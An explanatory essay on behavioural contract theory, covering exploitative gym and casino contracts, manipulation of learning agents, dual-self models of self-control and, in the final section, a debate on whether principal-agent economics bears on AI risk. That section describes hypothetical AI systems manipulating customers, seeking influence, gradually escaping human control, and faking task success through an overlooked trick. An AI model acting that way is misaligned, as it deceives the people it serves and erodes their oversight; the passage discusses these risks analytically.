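At $10 a visit, a biased member would never go. If she knows this, she is glad to pay a higher fee for free visits, because they get her to go on the five days when the effort is worthwhile. The naive member thinks she will go every day and get $100 of value. She goes five times, gets $75 of value and ends up paying $20 a visit.

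Free visits help one member commit herself and help the gym overcharge the other, but the gym offers them in both cases. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, make the same point about the 2004 model in general. The firm charges less per use than its cost for things like exercise, where the effort comes before the benefit, and more than its cost for leisure goods.

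DellaVigna and Malmendier tested these ideas in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, using records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. The average member without an employer's subsidy paid the club about $1,400 and could have saved about $600 of it.

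Choosing the monthly fee makes sense if members overestimated how often they would visit. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month, while the actual average was 4.2. At $10 each, 9.5 visits would have cost $95, more than the standard monthly fee of $85.

Other explanations fit some of the evidence. Members might dislike paying at the door, or might want free visits as an incentive to go. But neither motive explains the wrong predictions, or why monthly members, who paid extra for the right to leave at any time, were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, but not the predictions. DellaVigna and Malmendier therefore favour an explanation based on overconfidence, about either future self-control or future efficiency. The figures on overpayment come from the one member in seven without a subsidy, so they may not apply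 to everyone who joined.

The data also show the danger of inferring preferences from choices. An analyst who saw only the contracts and assumed that members chose rationally would have concluded that they attended at least twice a week.

### Sorting people by how naive they are

In the gym example, the firm knows how well each customer understands herself. Eliaz and Spiegler show that a firm that doesn't know this can find out by offering a menu of contracts.

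They describe a casino visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay at most $6. After one game, he will be willing to pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers a standard price of $6 per game and a promotion in which the first game is free and he can then buy ten more for a total of $49.99. A visitor who knows he will get hooked chooses the standard price, since he won't be tempted to continue at $6 a game. A visitor who doesn't know this takes the promotion, expecting to play only the free game, and ends up paying $49.99.

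The "imaginary" action of playing once attracts the visitor, and the casino earns its money from the "real" action of playing eleven times. In effect, the two sides are betting on whether the visitor's tastes will change. The bet is limited because the casino can see only what he does. If it charged more than $50 for the extra games, even a hooked visitor would stop.

Many people are only partly naive. To a visitor who thinks he has a probability θ of keeping his original tastes, the promotion is worth

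θ × 6 + (1 − θ) × (6 − 49.99) = 6 − 49.99(1 − θ).

He therefore takes it only if he thinks he has at least an 88% chance of stopping. To attract someone who puts the chance at 50%, the casino could pay visitors $19 if they stop after one game and charge them $30 if they play all eleven. This visitor sees equal chances of gaining $25 and losing $24, so he accepts. But a fully naive visitor would also prefer this deal to the first promotion, and the casino would earn only $30 from him instead of $49.99. Adding the new deal is profitable if there are fewer than about 1.2 fully naive visitors for every half-naive one.

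Eliaz and Spiegler characterize the firm's best menu of contracts when customers differ in naivety. Everyone below a certain level of naivety gets the same contract, which commits them to the action they prefer at the start. More naive customers get exploitative contracts, and the firm's profit rises with their naivety. The more naive a customer is, the better the terms look for the action he won't end up taking. *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents are Present Biased* (Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz, 2017) applies a similar idea to employment, with a "virtual" contract that naive employees plan to choose in the future and a "real" one that they end up choosing.

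### Mistakes that survive experience

A gym member who keeps records would eventually notice how rarely she goes. In the DellaVigna and Malmendier data, annual members in their second year went 27% more often on average than those in their first. This is consistent with some learning, since the average would rise if people who rarely went didn't renew. Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, ask what a principal can still gain when the agent's beliefs have to fit its experience.

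The agent has a simplified picture of what causes what and uses accurate data to estimate the relationships in it. In the main example, a marketer knows that cold calls inform customers and that informed customers buy more, but she overlooks the damage cold calls do to the firm's reputation.

Suppose the chance of a sale is 75% with calls and 55% without. The calls raise it by 40 percentage points through information and lower it by 20 through reputation. A marketer who always makes calls knows the 75% from experience, and that figure already includes the damage to the firm's reputation. But she thinks that if she stopped, the chance would fall by the full 40 points, to 35%.

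If the calls cost her $8 in effort, an informed marketer would need a bonus of $40 per sale to make the calls, because they raise her chance of earning the bonus by only 20 percentage points. The mistaken marketer needs only $20. If her base pay can't be negative and her alternative is worth nothing, both receive just the bonus. The informed marketer then earns $30 on average and the mistaken one $15.

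Schumacher and Thysen call this contract non-exploitative because the marketer still gets at least as much as she would from her alternative. She correctly predicts what she will earn by making the calls, so the participation constraint is the same as for an informed agent. Her mistake affects only the incentive constraint, which depends on what would happen if she did something else. But their definition of exploitation is narrow. The marketer earns $7 after effort, while an informed one would earn $22, so she loses most of the rent because of her mistake.

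Schumacher and Thysen prove that the contract is non-exploitative when the agent's picture is "perfect", meaning that it accounts for the link between any two factors that jointly influence a third. An agent whose picture is not perfect can also be wrong about ordinary results. Suppose a shop sells out whenever the weather is good or there is a street market. Each happens on half of all days, and they nearly always happen together. An assistant who treats the two as unrelated will expect to sell out on three-quarters of days instead of about half. She might then accept a commission that leaves her worse off than her alternative, even though her estimate would not match the shop's records.

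With a perfect picture, the agent often has no such warning. The marketer could discover her mistake by not making calls for a while, but she sees no reason to try. Schumacher and Thysen cite evidence that such mistakes last in practice. Managers of several large Indian textile factories didn't believe that basic practices such as inventory control raised productivity, and changed their minds only after substantial consulting and once the practices had worked.

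When the agent can be mistaken, the informativeness principle depends on the agent's beliefs. The principal ties pay to a signal only if the agent thinks it reveals something about effort beyond what output shows. Schumacher and Thysen suggest this is one reason firms often don't judge executives against their peers, even though standard theory recommends it.

### Generous at first, then nothing

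Guruganesh and colleagues replace the agent with a mean-based learner, which chooses actions based on their total payoffs so far. In the $60 project, the best fixed contract earns the principal $20 per round. Suppose instead that the principal and agent interact for 1,200 rounds, and the principal pays slightly more than $40 for success in the first 600 and nothing in the rest.

| After round | Total from no effort | Total from medium effort | Total from high effort |
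|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 900 | $0 | $3,000 | −$3,000 |
| 1,200 | $0 | $0 | −$12,000 |

The small extra payment keeps the agent at high effort during the first half. When the pay stops, high effort quickly falls behind medium effort, whose good record takes the whole second half to wear off. The agent therefore works unpaid for 600 rounds. The principal earns $20 per round in the first half and $30 in the second, an average of $25.

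Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract, because the agent falls through its list of actions once the pay stops. They prove that the best plan has this form whenever a project can only succeed or fail. With more possible outcomes, it is still the best plan if the principal may only scale all payments up or down together. Without that restriction, the principal can sometimes do better.

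In this example, the agent earns nothing, while a constant $40 payment would have given it $10 per round. But free fall can also benefit both sides. Suppose success is worth $200 to the principal and happens 45% of the time without effort, 60% of the time with medium effort, which costs the agent $9, and always with high effort, which costs it $57. The best fixed contract pays nothing, which gives the principal $90 per round and the agent $0. If the principal instead pays slightly more than $120 for success in the first half of the rounds and nothing afterwards, it averages about $100 per round and the agent about $27. The early payments lead the agent to do work that the principal wouldn't otherwise find worth paying for. Guruganesh and colleagues show that such cases aren't rare coincidences, and that the gain to both sides can be any number of times what they would otherwise earn.

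To earn more than the best fixed contract would, the principal has to know when the relationship will end. In the $60 project, a learner that stayed past round 1,200 would stop working, and one that left at round 600 would have earned the principal no more than a fixed contract. As the range of possible end dates widens, the extra profit that the principal can guarantee shrinks towards zero. If the agent has no swap regret, the principal can't beat the best fixed contract even when the end date is known.

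An ordinary employee would also notice the first month without pay, whatever the earlier months were like. The model is more convincing when the rewards are implicit. Guruganesh and colleagues mention interns, new team members and junior professors on committees, who must gradually work out which of their efforts others value.

### Persuading a learner

The same approach works with information in place of pay. *Persuading a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) drops the usual assumptions that the sender commits to a reporting rule and that the receiver updates its beliefs correctly. The receiver knows neither the rule nor the underlying odds and learns from past results how to respond to each message, so the sender no longer needs to make a credible promise.

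In the earlier example, an investor gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one, and 20% of projects are good. An adviser wants her to buy as often as possible. The adviser's best fixed rule is to recommend every good project and almost a quarter of the bad ones. Slightly more than half of the recommended projects are then good, so the investor learns to follow the advice and buys about 400 projects in 1,000.

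The adviser might try to build trust and then abuse it, by being honest about the first 750 projects and recommending all of the last 250. A mean-based investor would gain 150 from the honest advice and then lose 0.6 per project until that gain was gone. She would buy 150 projects in the honest period and 250 afterwards, again 400 in total. The adviser gains nothing because the investor has only two actions, buying and declining, and a no-regret learner with two actions has no swap regret either.

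The trick works when the investor has a third action. Suppose she can decline, take a small stake that gains 3 or loses 1, or take a large stake that gains 6 or loses 4. She prefers the small stake to declining if the chance of success is above 25%, and the large stake to the small one if it is above 50%. The adviser earns a commission of 1 on small stakes and 2 on large ones. Over 1,200 projects, the adviser can earn no more than 960 with any fixed rule.

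| Projects | Recommended | Good among these | Investor's choice | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 | 160 | 80 | Large stake | 320 |
| Last 800 | 800 | 160 | Small stake | 800 |

The adviser earns about 1,120. In the second period, only 20% of the recommended projects are good, so the investor should decline them all. But the small stake has a good record from the first period, and its running total doesn't fall to zero until the last project. The investor breaks even overall, just as the worker in the $60 project does.

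Lin and Chen extend the bounds that Deng and colleagues proved for Stackelberg games to persuasion and contracts. U* is the principal's best average payoff against an agent that responds perfectly. Against a learner with regret R over T rounds, the principal can secure U* minus an amount proportional to √(R/T). The principal can do this with the same strategy in every round, knowing only an upper bound on R. If the learner's swap regret is S, no strategy earns more than U* plus an amount proportional to S/T. For an agent whose regret and swap regret are both 1,000 after a million rounds, √(R/T) is about 0.03 and S/T is 0.001.

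The possible shortfall is the larger of the two because, as before, the principal has to give up some payoff to make the right action clearly better for the learner. These limits are for an agent with no private information.

### Lying to a partner

A principal that shares the agent's goals may also have a reason to send inaccurate messages. *Lying for the Greater Good* (Sürücü, 2014) describes a fully rational boss and an assistant who both want to buy a product at the lowest price. The boss sees the price in one market and reports it to the assistant, who compares it with the price in a second market and buys from one of them. But the first market is too complicated for the assistant, who remembers its prices only as "low" or "high" and uses one typical figure for each.

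Suppose prices in each market are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The assistant treats anything below $25 as $12.50 and anything above it as $62.50. If the true price in the first market is $30 and the boss reports it honestly, the assistant thinks of it as $62.50 and may overpay by up to $32.50 in the second market, for an average loss of $5.28. If the boss claims the price is $20, the assistant thinks of it as $12.50 and sometimes misses a cheaper offer in the second market, but the average loss is only $1.53. The boss does best by reporting a price in the category whose average is closest to the true price.

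The boss may not know how the assistant sorts prices. Sürücü considers three equally likely types of assistant and finds that the boss should understate prices between $25 and $37.50, overstate those between $62.50 and $75, and otherwise tell the truth. Each purchase can also reveal something about the assistant's type. For example, if the first price was low and the assistant buys in the first market when the second price is $20, he must be using a figure below $20 for the first price. The boss has a 9% chance of identifying the type after one purchase, 76% after ten and 99% after thirty. As he rules types out, he needs to lie less.

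In that version, the boss doesn't have to sacrifice anything to learn. In a second version, which has different types, a helpful lie can hide the difference between them. A boss who cares about later purchases then tells the truth slightly more often, accepting a larger loss now to learn which type he is dealing with.

Sürücü calls these lies "nudges" because they steer the assistant to a better choice without taking the choice away. They work because the assistant trusts the boss completely and acts as if each report were true. He knows that the boss may lie for their shared benefit, but he doesn't try to work out the true price. A wrong guess could undo the correction.

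### The dispute over paternalism

The boss's method would work equally well for a seller who wanted the assistant to overpay. Sürücü mentions models in which firms exploit consumers who sort prices into categories. In Luppi's model, two firms that would normally compete away their profits both make money. The same method can help people or exploit them, which is a reason to restrict what firms may offer. Opponents of paternalism (limiting or steering people's choices for their own good) reply that restrictions can also remove the help.

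The gym example supports both sides. Suppose a regulator required gyms to charge the $10 that each visit costs them. The biased member who knows she is biased would lose the free visits that get her to go. The naive member would now expect to go five times, so she would pay a $25 monthly fee. She would never go, and would lose $25 a month, the same as before.

Competition would help her more. If rival gyms drove their profits to zero, the monthly fee would fall to $50, the cost of her five visits. She would still overestimate how often she would go, but she would come out $25 ahead.

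The casino's customers would fare worse. Suppose each game costs $2 to run and several casinos compete. A visitor who knows himself can play one game for $2 and gain $4. To attract naive visitors, the casinos offer ever larger bonuses for playing just once, until they pay nearly $28 to anyone who stops after one game and charge $22 for all eleven. The naive visitor plays all eleven, so the casinos make no profit and he pays $22 for something he valued at $6 when he arrived. An honest casino couldn't win him over, because a $4 gain looks much worse to him than a bonus of nearly $28. Competition returns the firms' profits to customers, but here it also rewards the firm that tempts them into the most wasteful behaviour.

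Disclosure has a similar weakness. The casino could put up a sign saying that most visitors play all eleven games. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that naive customers may believe this about other people but not about themselves. Suppose the sign lowers a visitor's estimate of his chance of stopping from 100% to 80%. He will refuse the free-game promotion but still accept the deal that pays $19 for stopping and charges $30 for continuing. His loss falls from about $44 to $24, but it doesn't disappear, because the casino can adapt its contract to his remaining naivety.

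People who know they have self-control problems may look for contracts that restrain them. In a year-long field experiment with data-entry workers, *Self-Control at Work* found that some chose contracts that penalized low output and paid nothing extra for high output. These contracts raised their output. The employer and the workers both benefited from stronger incentives, so their interests partly coincided.

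But choosing a good restraint requires an accurate view of oneself. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment contracts can harm people who choose the wrong one, and presents evidence that they often do. For example, someone who thinks a temptation will be worth $20 to her might agree to a $25 penalty for giving in. If it turns out to be worth $30, she will give in and pay the penalty. A $35 penalty would have stopped her, but she saw no need for one that large.

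A regulator also has to decide which of a person's preferences to protect. The gambler wants one game when he arrives and eleven once he has started. Eliaz and Spiegler treat the casino's forecast of his tastes as correct and his own as mistaken. They note that this judgement doesn't affect the best menu but is crucial for any conclusion about welfare. The casino can earn its profit without deciding what is good for him. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the regulator, who does have to decide, can't do so just by observing his behaviour.

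Some rules need less of this judgement. The gyms' monthly contracts renewed automatically until the member cancelled, and on average members cancelled more than two months after their last visit. If memberships expired unless renewed, these members would save money, and regular visitors would only have to renew. But a present-biased member who wants to keep exercising may also put off renewing.

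## Can a far-sighted self control an impulsive one within the same person?

The gym member who pays a higher fee for free visits is choosing a contract for her own later self. Economists have modeled both parties as selves within one person, where the far-sighted self is the optimizer and the impulsive self is the limited agent. The impulsive self's limit has little to do with computation. Self-control problems stop people from carrying out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) notes in its background paper on Richard Thaler's Nobel prize.

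### The planner and the doers

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) divides a person into one planner and a separate "doer" for each period. Each doer decides how much to spend in its own period and cares only about the pleasure it gets from that spending. If the first doer could borrow freely, it would spend the person's lifetime income at once. The planner cares about the pleasure of all the doers but can't spend anything itself.

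The planner can impose a rule on the doers, such as a ban on borrowing, or leave the choice open and make them feel guilty about spending. Guilt makes a doer stop spending sooner, but it also spoils the pleasure of whatever the doer does buy. The planner therefore adds guilt only until any more would hurt today's doer as much as it would help later ones. A rule doesn't spoil that pleasure, but it can't allow for every legitimate exception, and someone else may have to enforce it.

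Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. An owner who handled the loans himself might interview every applicant, because interviews reveal things that a scoring formula misses. But a loan officer may be lazy or favour friends, so an owner who employs one might do better to insist on the formula. People adopt similar rules for themselves. Some savers put money into Christmas clubs, which for many years paid no interest, and some borrow against their own savings accounts at a higher rate than the accounts pay. Both practices look foolish unless the savers are protecting the money from their own doer.

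The journal version of the model came out in 1981. *Unfinished business*, a later paper on the same framework, lists temptation among the things still missing from that version.

### The price of resisting

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) divides a person into a patient long-run self and a new short-run self in every period. The selves agree about how pleasant each current outcome is, but the short-run self ignores the future. In each period the long-run self moves first and can change the short-run self's preferences, though doing so lowers utility for both. The short-run self then takes whichever action it now likes best. The long-run self has to decide again in every period how much control to use.

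Because the short-run self always best-responds, the long-run self can get any action she wants if she pays enough. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game is therefore equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, who maximizes the discounted sum over all periods of

u(a) − γ × [u(best) − u(a)].

Here u(a) is the current pleasure from the chosen action and u(best) is the most pleasure available in that period, so the bracket is the pleasure forgone. In this simplest version, the utility lost to self-control is proportional to that amount, and γ is the constant of proportionality.

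Suppose someone can have a treat worth 10 today or a better one worth 15 tomorrow, and the long-run self values each reward 10% less for every day of delay. Waiting is then worth 13.5 before accounting for self-control. If γ is 0.5, resisting today's treat lowers that by 5 to 8.5, which is less than 10, so the long-run self lets the short-run self have the treat. The long-run self would make the short-run self wait only if γ were below 0.35.

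The same trade-off reduces saving. Fudenberg and Levine consider a person who lives off her wealth and whose pleasure grows with the logarithm of her spending. If δ is the long-run self's discount factor, the best share of wealth to save in each period works out at

δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ)).

With δ at 0.9, she saves 90% if self-control takes no effort, 82% if γ is 1 and 60% if γ is 5. Saving takes effort twice, because she has to resist spending the money now and whatever she saves will tempt her again in the next period.

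### Why early decisions are cheap

Now suppose the person chooses today between a treat worth 10 tomorrow and one worth 15 the day after. Neither choice affects today's pleasure, so the short-run self is indifferent and the long-run self can have her way with almost no effort. She compares the discounted values, 9 and 12.15, and picks the larger treat. The model therefore reproduces present bias. But the early choice has to be binding, because if the person could change her mind tomorrow, she would face the first problem again and take the smaller treat.

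Commitment is valuable even to someone who would resist temptation. If γ is 0.2, she waits for the better treat, but the self-control this takes lowers her utility by 2. If she removed the temptation a day in advance, she would avoid that loss, a benefit worth 1.8 to her today.

Fudenberg and Levine extend the idea to a person who visits a bank and later a nightclub. At the bank there is nothing to buy, so she takes out only the cash she thinks she should spend. At the nightclub she spends all of it and needs no self-control. The plan fails only if she receives unexpected money. She spends all of any windfall up to γ times the cash she is carrying. With $300 in her pocket and γ at 0.05, she spends all of a $15 windfall but saves part of a larger one.

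The nightclub model also offers an explanation for a puzzle about risk. Many people refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under standard theory, someone who refused this bet at every level of wealth below $350,000 would also, with wealth of $340,000, refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670, which almost nobody would do. In the model, a person with $300 in cash and $300,000 in wealth turns down the small bet because a loss would take a third of her evening's spending, but she accepts the large one because she judges it against her wealth.

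The model makes early commitment slightly too easy. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, a delay of one period removes temptation. Someone who orders lunch an hour ahead then needs no self-control if a period lasts an hour, but needs the full amount if it lasts a day. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) removes this excessive sensitivity to timing by giving the short-run self a little foresight, so that temptation fades gradually as rewards move further away. Suppose the short-run self halves the value of a reward for each period of delay. It then prefers 10 now to 15 next period by 2.5, and this preference shrinks to 1.25 if both rewards are delayed by one more period and to about 0.6 if they are delayed by two. The revised model also tracks the person's recent use of self-control, which may affect how hard it is to use more.

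### When the planner can't read the doer's wishes

Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self knows how much pleasure each choice would bring. Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, study a planner who lacks this information. She can restrict the doer's choices without effort, but only the doer knows how much it values consumption in the current period.

Suppose a night out is worth either 3 or 6 to the doer, and the money spent on it would bring 4 in later pleasure. The planner wants the doer to go out only if the night is worth 6. The planner can't find out by asking, because a doer that ignores the future will always claim the night is worth 6. A ban would prevent even the worthwhile nights. But the doer dislikes work, and each extra hour reduces its pleasure by 1. The planner can therefore offer a choice between staying in with normal work hours and going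 out with four extra hours of work. A doer that values the night at 3 stays in, and one that values it at 6 goes out. The earnings from the extra work pay for later consumption.

If the planner knew the doer's wishes, she would have it work the maximum in the first period whatever it spent, because early earnings gain interest. When those wishes are hidden, she gives up some of that interest to reward a doer that spends little. The result is a rule people often set themselves, which Brocas and Carrillo sum up in their 2006 working paper as "work more today if you want to consume more today". The model also produces decreasing impatience, where people discount a given delay less when it lies further ahead, although the planner doesn't start with that preference. If the conflict is instead about "incentive salience", where the doer wants some things more strongly than they deserve, the planner's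 best rule is a cap on consumption.

### Learning about one's own willpower

No one else enforces rules like these. A person who puts the rent money in a separate envelope can always open it. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain why she might leave it closed. In their model, people don't know how strong their willpower is. They feel its strength when tempted but can't recall the feeling accurately afterwards, so they judge it by what they did.

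A runner, for example, can go out on each of two weekends. Staying at home is worth 1 to her, stopping halfway is worth 4, and finishing is worth 10, minus 4 for exhaustion. But on the morning of a run, staying at home feels worth 5. Halfway round, the exhaustion feels like 4 if she is strong-willed and 8 if she is weak-willed. Before exhaustion is counted, finishing is worth 6 more than stopping, so if only that day mattered, a strong-willed runner would finish and a weak-willed one would stop.

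On the second weekend she has no later run to think about, so that is how she will behave. In deciding whether to set out, she compares a payoff of 6 if she is strong-willed and 4 if she isn't with the 5 that staying home seems to offer. She goes only if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to be strong-willed.

This gives a weak-willed runner a reason to finish on the first weekend. If she stops and later remembers it, she will conclude that she is weak-willed and stay at home next time, which gives her 1 point instead of 4. In the moment, finishing feels 2 points worse than stopping, but it protects those 3 points. If she started with enough confidence and doesn't discount the second weekend, she finishes as long as she is at least two-thirds likely to remember a lapse. A training diary can therefore strengthen her resolve by making lapses harder to forget.

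The weak-willed runner imitates a strong-willed one, as the poacher imitated another type to fool the ranger. But the runner's deception helps the later self she fools, who would otherwise stay at home.

Confidence matters too. If the runner starts out only 40% sure that she has strong willpower and remembers every lapse, she will finish just two-thirds of the time when her willpower is in fact weak. Finishing a run is then evidence of strength, and it raises her belief to the 50% she needs to consider setting out again. If a coach had forced her to finish, she would have learned nothing about her willpower and would stay at home the next weekend. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that strict parents or rigid social norms can keep people from developing self-control of their own.

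Personal rules can also become too strict. Suppose the runner has a sore knee and knows she won't later be able to tell a good excuse from a bad one. She may run anyway to avoid looking weak to herself. Bénabou and Tirole explain miserliness and workaholism this way, and find that such compulsion is more likely in people with little confidence in their willpower.

They cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that supports part of this account. For each participant, the researchers found a small payment that he or she preferred today to a larger one in six days, though the preference reversed when both payments were ten days further off. When they offered the immediate choice again and said it would return four more times, 33% of participants switched to the larger payment, although they remained free to choose differently each time. When the researchers suggested that today's choice was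 the best guide to later ones, the figure was 46%, but the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. The results suggest that people treat a choice as a precedent, but don't show that imperfect memory is the reason.

### What an observer sees

An outside observer who wants to help such a person must work out which of the two selves produced each choice. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, studies this problem with an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2. Unlike Fudenberg and Levine's selves, the two systems may want different things even in the present. In his example, system 1 values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2, which is on a diet, values the doughnut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. System 2 decides, but incurs a control cost proportional to the value system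 1 gives up.

If that cost is 3 for each unit, the person behaves as if the doughnut were worth −1 + 3 = 2 and the smoothie 1, and eats the doughnut. An observer who sees only this choice can't distinguish her from a rational person who likes doughnuts better. The observer can tell the two cases apart from a choice for tomorrow if the systems discount differently. Suppose system 1 values tomorrow's rewards at 60% of today's and system 2 at 99%. The doughnut is then worth −0.99 + 1.8 = 0.81 and the smoothie 0.99, so she orders the smoothie.

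Peysakhovich simulated agents walking around a grid that contained both snacks. Agents that started near the doughnut ate it, and others took a detour around it. The width of the detour depended on whether system 1 foresaw that system 2 would step in later. A standard inference method that assumed a rational agent estimated that the agents liked doughnuts, even with plentiful data and the correct discount rates. An assistant that relied on this method would offer a doughnut to someone whose system 2 would rather have nothing.

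Methods with the right two-system model learned that only system 1 liked doughnuts. The method that wrongly assumed system 1 had foresight still ranked the snacks correctly, but the one that wrongly assumed it lacked foresight reached wrong conclusions. All of this assumes that system 2's values are the person's own, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

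### Evidence for two selves

Some of the best evidence that self-control has a cost comes from experiments on cognitive load, the mental effort of doing something else at the same time. Fudenberg and Levine cite two studies, from 1999 and 2000, in which people under load found temptation harder to resist. Unlike a cost proportional to the pleasure forgone, one that rises more steeply explains this, because effort already spent on one task makes further self-control harder.

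Benhabib and Bisin (2002), in *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions*, explain the same finding differently. In their model, keeping a goal in mind has a fixed cost in attention, which other tasks can raise. People give in to a temptation when the harm is smaller than this cost and resist it otherwise. The earlier choice between treats shows how the accounts differ when the stakes double:

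| Cost of self-control | 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 20 today or 30 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × pleasure forgone | Waits | Waits |
| 0.02 × pleasure forgone squared | Waits | Gives in |
| Fixed at 5 | Gives in | Waits |

An experiment that varied the stakes could therefore help to choose between them, though evidence that load weakens self-control can't.

People's demand for commitment is weaker evidence, because rival theories also predict it. In one survey that Bénabou and Tirole cite, 37% of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45% of those said their spending would otherwise "rise a great deal". The main rival, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, describes a person as a series of selves with the gym member's kind of present bias, none of which controls the others. If each self gives future rewards two-thirds of their weight, on top of ordinary discounting, the person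 takes the treat worth 10 today but chooses the one worth 15 when both are in the future, like the person whose γ was 0.5. The two theories also make the same prediction about windfalls at the nightclub if the weight on future rewards equals 1/(1 + γ).

A quasi-hyperbolic discounter who would resist a temptation anyway has no reason to pay to remove it, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's person would pay to avoid the effort of resisting. Benhabib and Bisin object that the usual quasi-hyperbolic models assume there is no internal self-control. They add that the experiments behind those models were designed to measure discounting in situations where people had no need to control themselves. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) derives self-control from hyperbolic discounting itself, through bargaining among a person's successive selves.

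Paying to avoid a temptation one would resist doesn't prove that there are two selves either. In a theory by Gul and Pesendorfer, a single self cares which options it will face, and may dislike having cake on the menu even if it would order salad. Fudenberg and Levine's model satisfies this theory's axioms when self-control costs are proportional, so we can't tell the two apart from people's choices. When those costs rise more than proportionally, the model allows behavior that the axioms rule out. For example, someone might choose salad over a biscuit, but switch to the biscuit when the menu also offers cake, because resisting both is too hard.

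Brain scans offer suggestive evidence, linking impulsive choices and long-term planning to different areas. Fudenberg and Levine call their model a better, "though still crude", fit for the brain than quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and say it could equally well describe one self with two subsystems. In slides on their own model, Brocas and Carrillo (2005) wrote that neuroscience supported both a conflict between short-sighted and far-sighted systems and limited access to information within the brain. But they had no evidence yet that the far-sighted system was in charge or that the short-sighted one held the private information.

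### Whose welfare counts?

Even if there are two selves, the planner's preference may not be the right one to follow. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but at dinner time will want meat. If he shops at three, knowing that his tastes will change doesn't tell him which to buy. He has a reason to commit himself to fish only if he regards his afternoon preference as the right one. The case for commitment is clearer for someone who always orders too much in restaurants because she is hungry and the food smells good. She recognizes this as a mistake and would be glad to order in advance.

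Fudenberg and Levine's selves disagree less than the man does with himself, because they share the same current tastes and the long-run self wants every later short-run self to do well. The long-run self also counts the strain of self-control as a real loss, so giving in is sometimes her best choice. Bénabou and Tirole's compulsive runner, by contrast, may resist even when she would be better off indulging, because she fears setting a precedent.

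Some people seem to know this about themselves. In experiments by Kivetz and Simonson, about a quarter of participants chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over a cash prize of equal or greater value. When the alternative was credit towards their grocery bills, 92% took the cash. Those who chose the luxury said they wanted to commit themselves to some enjoyment, because they would otherwise have spent the money on things like rent.

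## What if the boundedly rational party is the one in charge?

An employer who writes contracts for error-prone workers is a rational principal with a limited agent. The roles are reversed when a child inherits a fortune and needs advisers who understand money far better than she does, but she hires them and sets their terms. A dispute about AI arose over whether such a principal should worry about how clever her agents are.

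### Are smarter agents harder to control?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, such as a system that might raise a company's profits by manipulating its customers. Some systems would also come to seek influence for its own sake, and people would gradually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a principal-agent problem, and that the large economic literature on such problems gave no support for such an extreme outcome.

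Hanson found it plausible that when agents' work is hard to observe, the rents they earn grow roughly in proportion to the value of that work. More capable agents would then earn more rent, but people would also get more from them. In Christiano's scenario, as Hanson read it, what people lose to their agents grows so fast that people end up worse off than before.

Economists have found that agency problems get harder when agents can hide more, when results depend more on luck, and when agents can easily coordinate. According to Hanson, they haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and those agents still earn modest rents. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for advisers would be worse off with more capable ones. He thought anyone who believes AI is different has to argue for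 it.

The models Hanson relied on usually make the principal perfectly rational too, so they can't show what happens when the agent is much smarter than the principal. In the online discussion, he said that models with limited principals and rational agents did exist and showed no huge added rents. Wei Dai, another participant, had found none in the five reviews Hanson cited, and asked which models he meant. Hanson sent a link to a literature search and later three papers. Dai replied that in all three, either the agent was the limited party or both parties were equally limited.

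Another participant raised the extreme case of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Its owner would be a very limited principal, and the machine would destroy almost everything the owner valued. The participant agreed that this was not very likely, but thought it showed that an agent's intelligence can make an agency problem much worse.

### What the economic models leave out

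Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in a 2020 review, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

They concluded that the literature doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario but has little bearing on it. Christiano told them he expected AI systems to earn only ordinary rents, and the main loss to come later, when the systems used their accumulated wealth and influence for their own ends. Principal-agent models cover how much an agent can extract from a job, but not what it does with the proceeds.

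A different fear, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an AI system will carry out its task in a disastrous way that nobody anticipated. Most principal-agent models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take.

A model can easily drop that assumption. Suppose the principal in the earlier $60 project pays $20 for success but has never thought of a trick that lets the agent fake success for $2. The agent uses the trick and keeps $18, while the principal loses $20 instead of gaining an average of $20. But this result follows directly from the assumption that she overlooked the trick. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubted that such models would teach us much about AI accidents, where the main uncertainty is what the principal will overlook.

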